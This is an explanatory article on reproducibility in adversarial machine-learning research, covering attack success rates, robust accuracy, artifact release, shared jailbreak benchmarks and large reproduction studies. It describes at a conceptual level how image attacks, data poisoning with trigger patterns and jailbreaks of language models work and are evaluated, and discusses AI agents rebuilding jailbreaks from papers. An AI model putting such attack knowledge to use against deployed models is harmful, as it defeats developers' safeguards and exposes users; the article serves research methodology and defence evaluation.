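# Reproducibility Standards for Adversarial Machine Learning Research: Code, Weights and Containerised Evaluation

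## What determines the result of an attack experiment

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. An attack is a method for deliberately making a model behave wrongly, and a defence is a change to a model or system meant to make attacks fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers posted between 2021 and July 2024. The main result of an attack paper is usually a percentage, such as "the attack succeeds on 90% of inputs". Reproducibility standards are the rules and customs about what authors release so that others can obtain the same percentage.

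Among the attacks covered here, those on image classifiers have been studied the longest. The attacker alters a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong category. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which a model learns, for instance so that the trained model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. A jailbreak gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

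The victim model is the model on which researchers test an attack. The threat model is the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and available resources. A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. For images, the threat model usually also limits the size of the change. A common limit, 8/255, lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

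### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack counts as successful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{test cases that the judge counts as successes}}{\text{test cases attacked}}$$

The judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Robust accuracy describes the same experiment by the share of inputs that the victim model still classifies correctly under attack.

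Take an invented paper. It attacks a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using 1,000 test images and a cap of 8/255. Before the attack the classifier gets 900 images right. The attack turns 360 of those 900 into errors, so the ASR is 360/900, or 40%. For robust accuracy, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives a formula that adds the images the model already had wrong to those the attack broke:

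$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{100 + 360}{1000} = 54\%$$

These figures are realistic. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for such classifiers, lists a top CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy without an attack and about 67% under attack at the same cap.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an attack on it to count. If the invented paper drops that condition and counts every image that ends up with a wrong label, its ASR is 460/1,000, or 46%. If it counts only the 360 new errors but divides by all 1,000 images, the ASR is 36%. The same run can therefore give an ASR of 36%, 40% or 46%, and readers cannot interpret the figure without knowing which images the numerator and denominator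 include.

### What fixes the number

Besides the formula, eight things fix the result. The table follows the invented paper through them.

| What fixes the number | In the invented paper | What a second team gets wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | One particular trained classifier | Retrains from the description, gets a weaker classifier and credits the attack with the difference |
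| The test subset | The first 1,000 of 10,000 test images | Draws another 1,000 and takes the luck of the draw for a real difference |
| The attack code and its settings | The authors' program, with one step size | Chooses a step size that suits the attack badly and breaks 300 images instead of 360 |
| The budget | 100 steps from each of 10 starting points | Takes 20 steps from one starting point and reports a sturdier victim |
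| The judge | Any wrong label counts | Demands one particular wrong label, which is harder, and reports a lower ASR |
| The software versions | The libraries of the year of publication | Installs current versions, on which the old code stops or behaves differently |
| The hardware | One type of graphics processor (GPU) | Gets slightly different rounding, and a few borderline images change sides |
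| The random seeds, which fix the "random" choices a program makes | One stated seed | Starts the search elsewhere and gets a somewhat different count |

These do not all matter equally, and the evidence on some of them is thin. For image attacks, the weights are probably among the most important. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce a classifier without them, using a recipe published by Gowal and colleagues with the same architecture, amount of synthetic training data and number of passes through it. The retrained model reached 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with the 63.58% Gowal and colleagues had reported, and a careful recheck of code, architecture and settings did not close the gap. This is one recipe, and the paper acknowledges that an exact match may be possible. Still, the gap is about five times the difference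 between the top two CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues list. A second team that retrained the invented victim and got 50% could easily conclude that the attack was stronger than originally claimed.

The training seed is one likely source of such gaps. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in certified robustness (robustness that a program can prove, as opposed to robustness against an attack someone tried) between models that differ in their random seed. Quantisation, or storing weights at lower numerical precision, also amplifies small errors and tends to reduce robustness, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, because comparisons against any other model may not match the paper.

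Testing on a subset of images introduces ordinary sampling error. When robust accuracy is near 54%, two random draws of 1,000 images will often differ by two percentage points and occasionally by four, even if nothing else changes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing a result from estimating a probability. If 360 of 900 attacks succeeded, that count describes what happened in the experiment. A claim that the attack is better than an older one is about its underlying probability of success over all the cases the threat model covers, which the 40% success rate only estimates. Naming the exact images lets a second team check the description but does not reduce the sampling error in the estimate.

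Attack settings can have much larger effects. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings of the same attack can change its success rate by orders of magnitude, and they ask authors to report every setting and how they chose it. Budgets and judges can also greatly change the success rate, most of all for jailbreaks, where deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement.

Software, hardware and seeds mostly affect results through small numerical differences. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and a GPU that adds many numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) finds that adversarial robustness is vulnerable to this run-to-run variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model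 Seeds* cites a 2025 competition for programs that prove robustness, in which the same check gave different results on different hardware. Attack experiments are likely to be sensitive to such differences because an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the border between two categories, where a rounding difference can change the label back.

The usual size of the effect is less clear. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* reports consistent results from three experiments run with and without a software patch that makes GPU operations repeatable. Croce and colleagues pin exact library versions, but they also found that four random seeds gave very similar robust accuracy. By contrast, *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs, found that success rates were sensitive to the random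 starting point. Both findings can be true because the RobustBench evaluation runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so a bad start in one attack often does not change the result. A single optimisation has no other attack to make up for a bad start. *SoundBreak* fixes its seeds in response, which makes a run easier to repeat but does not show whether the seed was a lucky one. Running many seeds would show this, but a single attack in that study took 20 to 25 GPU-hours to train.

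The list is longer for other kinds of attack. For a jailbreak, Chouldechova and colleagues include the victim's configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model), the temperature (how much randomness there is in its choice of words) and the limit on answer length. If the victim is a commercial service, the configuration also includes the dated version of the model. Data poisoning takes place during training, so the whole training run is part of the experiment, and a second team that repeats the training produces a different victim model.

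### Reproducing and replicating a result

An artifact is code, data, weights, scripts or anything else that authors release with a paper so that others can check it. Reproducing a result means obtaining it by running the authors' artifacts, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new code or data.

Older papers may use "replicability" and "reproducibility" in the opposite senses to newer ones. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a publisher of computing research, began to attach badges to papers whose results others had confirmed. It used "replicability" for rerunning the authors' artifacts and "reproducibility" for confirming a result without them. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined the words the other way round and noted that ACM's usage contradicted that of computational science and several other fields.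 ACM then swapped its two definitions, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, but did not change the badges on existing papers. "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 therefore means roughly the same as "Results Reproduced" on one from 2021.

ACM and the National Academies still define replication differently. ACM requires the new team to develop its own artifacts independently, while the National Academies require new data. If a second team writes its own version of the invented attack and runs it on the same 1,000 images, ACM would call that a replication. It fits neither of the National Academies' definitions, because the code is new but the data are the same.

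Standards differ on how closely a reproduced result must match the original. The National Academies expect nearly identical digits in many cases. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which preserves the first version of the badge rules, calls for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, provided that the differences do not change the paper's main claims. For the invented paper, 53.8% in place of 54% would surely pass. A result of 52% might pass if the claim is that the attack works, but fail if the claim is that it beats an older attack by one point.

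A container image is a stored file system that holds a program and all the software it needs. A tool such as Docker runs the image and builds it from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The Dockerfile cannot replace the image, because a later build may fetch newer versions of the same libraries. The image does not readily show how it was built, so the 2023 badge rules of SOSP, an operating systems conference, published on the website sysartifacts, require any artifact with a container to include a script that creates the container from scratch.

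A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, a study of machine-learning papers at security conferences (not attack papers alone), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out that errors in the original code carry over into the reproduction. If the invented attack program has a bug that lets it change pixels by 16 steps instead of 8, everyone who runs it will get 54% again. Only someone who reads the code or writes a new version is likely to notice the bug. Such checking is slow; according to Carlini and colleagues, researchers who re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing their security.

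### Why attack results are harder to check than ordinary accuracy

Suppose the second team's new version of the attack breaks only 280 images, which puts robust accuracy at 62% instead of 54%. In ordinary machine learning, a disagreement like this is comparatively easy to trace, because accuracy is an average that researchers compute by running the model on the test images and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so in the definition that Croce and colleagues use, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change that the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, and computing the exact value is intractable in general, so an attack searches for one harmful change per image and can miss one that exists.

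Write $f$ for the classifier, $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes (including no change at all), and $\delta_A(x_i)$ for the change that attack $A$ settles on for image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$. Each bracket below equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i+\delta_A(x_i))=y_i\big]}_{\text{robust accuracy measured with attack } A}$$

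An image that survives every allowed change also survives the one that $A$ tried, so the right-hand side is never smaller than the left. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness to the best attack. If a better attack breaks 60 of the 540 images that survived the invented one, the bound drops from 54% to 48%. The 54% was correct for the first attack but overstated the classifier's robustness.

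A successful attack is easier to check than a failed one. Anyone with the weights and the altered image can confirm a success in seconds by checking that the label is wrong and the change is within the cap. A failure may mean that the victim resists the attack or that the attack has a bug. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. An attack without bugs can also fail against a vulnerable victim. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which indicates how the output responds to small changes in the input, and a defence can scramble the gradient without stopping the harmful changes from working. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly prove weak against attacks that their designers had not foreseen.

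Some tests can expose a broken attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that success rises as the cap on changes loosens and that many small steps beat a single step. With no cap, success should reach 100%, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference if the search has finished. The second team with its 62% should run all of these tests, and a failure would suggest a bug in its version of the attack. However, an attack can pass every test and still miss changes that a better attack would find. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound on the true value, but Croce and colleagues note that this bound is often far too low, especially for models that weren't trained with such proofs in mind.

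## Four views of what an attack paper should release

Researchers disagree about whether an attack paper should release everything that determines its result, from the victim model's weights to the random seeds, or just a good description of the attack. Some want everything published. Others put little trust in a result until someone has obtained it with newly written code. A third group cares mostly that researchers test all attacks under the same conditions, and a fourth would keep working attack code out of general circulation because it can do harm.

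Many researchers hold more than one of these views, and few of the arguments were first made about attack papers. Carlini and colleagues wrote for people who build defences, Olszewski and colleagues studied machine learning in security as a whole, and the case for re-implementation comes from machine learning in general. Some of these arguments become stronger when applied to attacks, and some become weaker.

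### Publish everything

Carlini and colleagues point out that even a very careful evaluation can contain a subtle but fundamental mistake, and outsiders are more likely to find it if they can run the same program on the same model. They therefore ask for the full source code, the trained model that produced the published numbers, and a script that runs the whole defence on a given input with a single command.

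This view treats the code as the definitive description of the method, because a conference paper, often limited to eight pages, rarely has room for every detail. Releasing the weights helps because some researchers cannot afford to train the model themselves. A script should give newcomers a simple and correct way to try one input, since developers usually write code to get through a full evaluation as fast as possible. An installation guide should list every dependency, meaning the outside software the program needs.

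The checklist by Carlini and colleagues puts releasing code and models among the items where a lapse probably ruins the evaluation. Releasing the code of a new attack comes much later, among items that apply to only a minority of papers. That order makes sense for defence papers, since many of them rely on existing attacks. In an attack paper the new attack is the contribution, so the same reasoning would move its code to the top. The equivalent package would contain the attack code, the victim model's weights and one command that attacks a given input. Authors could also include the altered inputs, so that others can check the claimed successes directly. Attack papers should also follow the checklist in showing that a new attack works on defences already known to be broken, or on models deliberately built to be breakable. A second team can then try its own copy of the attack on those cases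 first.

Olszewski and colleagues arrived at a longer list after trying to run the code from 298 papers and failing with more than half of it. They want authors to state the exact version of every library and supply a container image or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with everything already installed). All the files, including the scripts that prepare the data, should be in one place. The instructions should give exact commands, and authors should check that a non-expert can follow them. The code should also cover every claim in the paper, unlike one program they ran that was supposed to demonstrate a gain in performance but printed only "DONE!". Where possible, the code should output the paper's tables and figures.

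*Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025), which covers machine learning in general, also recommends automated tests, fixed seeds and a licence. Most researchers post their code on GitHub, whose terms allow others only to view unlicensed code and copy it within the site. About half of the repositories linked from papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, have no licence file.

The best argument for all this work is that other people can then check a result quickly. Using a trained model and thorough instructions, Olszewski and colleagues reproduced a paper on cookie-consent notices in under ten minutes. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-examined earlier ones. More papers would probably do so if a check took minutes instead of months.

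The extra work falls on the authors, though. Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge that research groups race to publish, and that those that skip tests and documentation publish sooner. They also warn that heavy-handed demands for testing could push authors to withhold their code.

### Re-implement from the paper

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argues that rerunning a paper's original code is barely worth the trouble. (Drummond calls rerunning "replicability" and obtaining the result in a different way "reproducibility", the reverse of the usage here.) Drummond was arguing against a 2007 article in which sixteen machine-learning researchers wrote that sharing the full code would make reproducibility quite easy.

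Drummond's main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he concluded that light takes time to travel. Many of his contemporaries preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its interaction with its moons. Most scientists accepted Rømer's conclusion only after 1729, when James Bradley reached it from small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Repeating Rømer's observation with the same telescope would not have ruled out the rival explanations, because they would have fitted the new results equally well.

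Drummond concludes that a second experiment is more persuasive the more it differs from the first, so an exact rerun is the weakest confirmation. Drummond thinks rerunning mainly catches fraud, which is too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers. Drummond also argues that reviewers are unlikely to study the scripts closely and that regenerating a paper's tables does little to validate it. Drummond accepts that there may be other good reasons to collect research software. Restating the case in *Reproducible research: a minority opinion* (2018), Drummond argues that the effort involved would not serve any research discipline well.

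The plainest reason to want new code is that rerunning the original repeats its bugs. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) cite tests from the 1990s in which researchers gave the same inputs and settings to several independently written programs for the same algorithm. The outputs agreed to only one significant figure, a problem that rerunning any one of the programs would not have revealed.

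In *Reproducible Research: With Us or Against Us?*, the statistician Peng (2012) replied to another of Drummond's essays, more or less agreeing with all its objections but drawing the opposite conclusion. *SoK*, a survey of replication in computer security, summarises Peng's general position as being that replication is the ultimate standard but often takes too many resources, and that reproducing the result from the original code and data can then serve as a minimum. *SoK* itself is closer to Drummond, since it treats reproduction as useful but insufficient and calls for replication to test how far a claim holds.

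#### Raff's 255 papers

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, uses personal records to estimate how often a paper's results can be reproduced from the text alone. The records cover 255 papers, published since 1984, whose algorithms Raff first tried to implement between 2012 and 2017 while building a machine-learning library, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For a claim that one method beats others, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match the paper's, and as a last resort Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

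By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), Raff's plain-language account of the study in The Gradient, gives the rate as 62%, and other researchers have repeated that figure.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers that stated their settings were reproduced more often, as were papers with more tables and fewer equations per page. The strongest relationship was with readability, which Raff measured by the number of readings it took to write a mostly complete implementation. Every paper that needed only one reading was reproduced. Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers. Raff also wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Some of that gap may have other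 causes, such as the encouragement a reply can give to the person doing the work.

Papers with released code were not significantly more reproducible than papers without it (p = 0.213, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five). Raff deliberately ignored released code and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it. The study therefore tested whether papers with released code are easier to reproduce without using that code. It did not measure how much the code would help someone who used it.

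The 63.5% success rate also reflects one person's skills and interests. Many of the algorithms were well known, and lecture notes were available to fill gaps in the papers, which would push the rate up. But Raff suspects that specialists would have succeeded with papers he could not reproduce, and he regards the figure as a lower bound. The sample covers machine learning in general, so the rate for attack papers could be quite different. The rate also doesn't measure effort, and the longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

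#### Whether code can do harm to the paper

Raff and Farris go further than the study did, arguing that open code is valuable but that conferences should not force authors to submit it, partly because a requirement creates a moral hazard. Authors who attach code can leave awkward details out of the paper, and reviewers can confirm that the program works without checking that it does what the paper describes. Without code, other people will adopt a method only once they have built it from the description, which gives authors a reason to describe it properly.

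Their main example is word2vec, a widely used 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Its users relied on the original program or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program does not follow the steps described in the paper. Raff and Farris think that the authors would have had to correct the paper much sooner if they had never released the code. That is possible, but the example also supports releasing code, because someone could document the mismatch only by comparing the code with the paper. Without the code, the mismatch might have shown up as a long run of unexplained failures.

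Under this view, authors would have to describe the attack clearly enough for others to implement it, state every setting and how they chose it, and answer questions after publication. Raff suggests that conferences allow longer papers and let authors update them as questions come in. Raff and Farris want conferences to accept and reward research on reproducibility itself.

Re-implementing an attack is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If a second team writes its own version of the invented attack and also breaks 360 of 900 images, it has confirmed more than any rerun of the original code could. If it breaks only 280, either version may contain a bug, and the quickest way to find out is to compare the two programs step by step, which requires the original code. Re-implementation therefore seems the better way to confirm an attack, but released code is still valuable for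 explaining disagreements, which counts against the suggestion that withholding it would improve matters.

### Compare on a shared benchmark

Suppose two jailbreak papers release everything, and running their code exactly reproduces the published success rates of 90% and 70%. A reader still can't tell which attack is stronger, because the first paper may allow a hundred attempts per request and count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while the second allows one attempt and counts only detailed, harmful answers.

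The effect can be very large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight jailbreaks on three language models under several judges. Attacks that use less widely spoken languages ranked first, with a mean ASR of 96.0%, when the judge only checked that standard refusal phrases were absent. They ranked last, with 2.7%, when another language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Both papers in the example above could therefore be reproducible and still report results this far apart for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

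People who hold this view would rather put the effort into a harness, which is shared code that runs many attacks on the same data, models and judge. Authors would adapt their attacks to the harness and accept its test cases, budget and definition of success. Croce and colleagues run RobustBench in a similar way for defences, and do the standard evaluation independently of the people who submit models. For papers that report an attack success rate outside any harness, Nguyen and colleagues recommend an explicit definition of success, the same number of responses for each attack compared, and a judge whose accuracy has been checked. They also want authors to report how failures add up over repeated requests, because a model that refuses once may comply later.

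Benchmark organisers may even choose an attack's settings on its authors' behalf. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, tests each attack's documented variants on about 15 prompts excluded from the final test. It warns that an attack's originally published success rate may not reflect how well the attack works under the benchmark's conditions.

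A low score in the harness may also mean that the organisers adapted the attack badly. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted all eight jailbreaks to the models and computing power they had, and say that they did not intend to match the original scores. They also acknowledge that some details of how they selected responses for judging remain unspecified, so their main table does not compare the attacks under equal conditions. A shared benchmark needs complete documentation as much as a single paper does, and the natural way to check the harness version of an attack is to compare it with the original code.

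New attacks also appear faster than people can add them by hand. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses AI agents to rebuild attacks from their papers and put them into one harness, which combines the shared test with re-implementation from the text. It notes that general-purpose paper-to-code agents often fail at this, because a jailbreak's result depends on subtle choices in how the victim model generates its answers and how the judge scores them. If specialised agents can do it reliably, the main objection to re-implementation, the human time it takes, is much weaker.

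### Control access to attack code

Attack code differs from most other research software mainly because running it to check that it breaks a model is the same act as running it to break the model for another purpose. A stranger who reruns an ordinary image classifier usually wastes some time at worst, but one who reruns a working jailbreak may obtain the harmful answer that the model's developer was trying to prevent. The authors cannot recall the code once people have copied it.

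The qualities that make an artifact easy to check also make it easy to misuse. A container with everything installed, a single command and instructions that a non-expert can follow all reduce the skill a user needs. A harness that collects dozens of working attacks reduces it further. Someone worried about misuse can still support checking, and can ask authors to give the full package only to a limited group, such as a conference committee, researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified, or the developer of the victim model. Everyone else would get a description of the attack and the results.

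Some authors already do something similar for privacy reasons. Olszewski and colleagues re-examined artifacts from the USENIX Security 2022 conference and found two papers whose authors had shown sensitive user data only to the conference's committee. They accept that authors can have legitimate reasons not to release everything, but their examples are private data, start-up companies and intellectual property, and they leave open how to judge a paper whose artifacts nobody else can see.

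Organisations are the most visible holders of this view. The access rules for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* are the main current example for attacks. In an earlier case, in 2019, OpenAI withheld information and data about its language model GPT-2 because of security concerns. Raff noted that other people were already trying to reproduce the results.

Opponents often cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that designers of a defence should assume attackers know how it works. The principle is good advice for designing a defence, but it doesn't settle when to publish an attack. A developer who accepts it may still need months to fix a weakness, and attackers can do damage with a ready-made tool in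 the meantime.

A more serious problem is that a good paper may give away the attack without any code. If the text is clear enough for an independent team to re-implement the method, as Raff would like, capable attackers can do the same, and withholding the code only delays them. Agents that rebuild attacks from papers would shorten the delay. Controlling access effectively may therefore require restricting parts of the description too, which would prevent other teams from checking the method independently, as well as from rerunning the code.

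### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is over what "reproducible" means. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note that a paper's use of the term is often unclear, and they propose dividing the research into eight topic areas. Someone who praises released code for allowing a quick rerun and someone who complains that a rerun doesn't test the idea can both be right. Other disagreements arise because people expect different answers to factual questions.

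The most basic question is whether released code and weights reproduce the published numbers. If they usually do, publishing everything provides an easy check that catches at least some errors. Otherwise, authors are going to a lot of trouble for little benefit, unless better packaging would fix the problem. Olszewski and colleagues expect conference committees and containers to help. Drummond would expect a committee that regenerates a paper's tables to add little even when everything runs.

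Researchers also disagree about why results conflict. Missing files and settings would be a reason for fuller release, and errors in the authors' programs or descriptions would be a reason for re-implementation. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise conflicts that arise because papers used different budgets and judges, and neither remedy helps much with those.

Commercial models cause problems for almost every view. Researchers who attack such a model cannot release its weights or put it in a container, because only the company has the weights. A second team that writes its own attack may face a newer version of the model than the first team did. Benchmark organisers can at least run all their attacks in the same week, but their results may not apply to the model that the company offers a few months later.

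Whether to withhold attack code depends on how much working code would help an attacker who already has the paper, and how much defenders and other researchers would lose without it. Both probably vary a great deal between attacks. Code that fools a classifier of small photographs helps a criminal very little, so there is hardly any reason to restrict it, while a reliable jailbreak for a widely used language model is a much harder case.

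## Whether released code and weights give the published numbers

Released code and weights usually do not give the published numbers, at least at the first attempt. In nearly every large count, most released research code either stops with an error or runs without producing the figures in the paper. Code that finishes but gives different numbers seems to be much rarer. These counts cover security research, defences or machine learning in general. The one large study of attacks alone, *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents write new programs instead of running the original code.

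### A decade of security papers

Olszewski and colleagues searched the proceedings of the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 for all papers that reported training a machine-learning model and measuring its performance. They found 744, including some on attacks against models, but also others on malware detectors and password guessers. They looked for code in the papers, on the authors' websites and through search engines, and found it for 298 papers, or 40%.

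They then tried to run all 298 artifacts under fixed rules. A reviewer followed the authors' instructions and spent at most an hour fixing problems. If the authors had not supplied a trained model, the reviewer trained one for ten hours, regardless of the recommended training time. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Another reviewer checked each outcome, and the team kept the most favourable one. The whole study took about eight person-years.

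Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked an argument, a file or an output needed for the comparison, and 4% gave a different result from the paper's. Only 20% gave the claimed result, or about 60 papers, 8% of the original 744.

About 60 artifacts agreed with their papers and about a dozen disagreed, so when the code produced a comparable number, it matched the paper's roughly five times out of six. The broken artifacts might do worse if someone repaired them, because authors who package their code well may also be more careful in other ways. Still, the study gives little reason to think that most unreproduced results are false, since in most cases nobody got a number to compare.

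The rules were strict about time but lenient about how closely results had to match. A persistent team could probably have reproduced more than 20%, because a researcher who badly wants to compare a new attack with an old one will spend more than an hour on the old one's code, and some of the models needed months of training. The 5% tolerance is generous for attack papers. If it means 5% of the published figure, a paper that reports 54% robust accuracy would pass with anything from about 51% to 57%, and many papers claim improvements smaller than that.

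Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model. This may be the study's most damaging figure for attack papers, because a second team without the weights has to attack a different model. The retrained copy of Gowal and colleagues' classifier, for example, had a robust accuracy almost 6% lower than the original's in relative terms, and would have failed even this tolerance. Retraining is also harder when authors don't say which examples they trained on, and only 22% of the artifacts split the data into training and test sets in a way that others could repeat.

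Olszewski and colleagues describe five common faults, of which problems with software dependencies were the most frequent. Authors often didn't state which version of a library they had used, and the current version didn't work. Some repositories from as late as 2022 relied on the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and the standard installer no longer supplied that version.

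Missing files were another common fault. Programs called functions from files that the authors had not uploaded, or loaded trained models that nobody could download. One repository supplied data, functions and an outline, but users had to write the experiment themselves.

Instructions were also often poor. In 13% of the artifacts, the README contained only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program.

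Special hardware was a problem mostly when authors had not released their data. One repository had clear instructions for every file but no data, and its scripts for collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

Finally, many authors had released a demonstration or a tool that would process one example but not the whole evaluation, and had never meant the code to reproduce the paper. Only 43% of the artifacts produced output that corresponded to the paper's claims.

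Attack papers are probably less prone to hardware problems than other security research but more prone to dependency problems, because an attack often has to work with the victim model's software as well as its own.

The text of the papers did not always fill the gaps. Of the 744 papers, 267 did not describe the model's settings and 165 described only some of them. About 36% of the papers used data that the authors had collected but not released, and nine in ten of those gave no reason for withholding it. Re-implementing from the paper instead of running the authors' code can therefore be difficult, because authors who release only the paper may not have described the settings in it.

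### What newer checks have found

The study's latest papers are from 2022, when researchers had to fix every broken installation by hand. AI agents can now do much of that work, and researchers have used them to check far more papers. None of the newer checks described below focuses on attacks, or even on security.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025 for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their agent, AuditOwl, reads a paper's code and looks for the part that produces each result. Code was available for 87 of the papers, a far higher proportion than in the security study. But AuditOwl found the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8 of the 100 papers.

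The agent also reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This suggests that individual findings are fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

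SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, went further and ran the experiments. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes the results. SAI reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Only 104 had released code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims and eight confirmed more than 80%.

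The median paper had between 28% and 30% of its claims confirmed. The reasons for failure were much the same as in the security study, except that some papers also depended on publicly available models that had since gone offline. Fully reproducing a paper cost about $8,900 at the median and more than $100,000 for 17 papers, so some claims may have gone unconfirmed because nobody could afford to test them properly.

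The largest check was a public contest that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran with the research platform AlphaXiv from July 15 to August 2, 2026. According to the instructions for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the goal was to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. Participants chose a paper, assigned a coding agent to it and published a logbook of the experiments. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproducible. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or in dispute.

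| Check | Papers | With released code | Strictest measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues | 744 from security conferences, 2013–2022 | 40% | 20% of those with code gave the claimed result |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 from NeurIPS 2025 | 87% | 8% had code for every traced result |
| SAI, as reported by 机器之心 | 168 oral papers from ICML 2026 | 62% | 8% of 105 reproductions confirmed over 80% of claims |
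| Hugging Face contest, as reported by Abid | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | Not reported | 12% fully reproduced |

The last three results are similar mostly by coincidence, because they measure different things. The standards behind them are also stricter than they might seem. If a paper makes ten claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding up in a check, all ten will hold up only about a third of the time. Complete success can therefore be rare even when most individual claims are sound. This can't fully explain the contest's result, though, since 49% of its papers had no confirmed claims. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and tests that were too small.

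The contest's results also need to be read with caution, despite its size. Participants picked their own papers. An automated judge assessed the logbooks, and according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), confirmed claims earned a place on the leaderboard, while a separate prize of $500 in computing credits went to the best negative result. People checked the winning entries, which are a small share of the 6,816 logbooks. Independent teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers, about 11% of the total. When two agents disagree about a paper, at least one of them has made a mistake or tested something different, and the same can happen when only one agent has examined a paper.

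Complaints from people who tried to use the code are another, less artificial source of evidence. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected such complaints from the GitHub pages of 1,149 machine-learning papers to test whether agents can recognise the obstacles that real users meet.

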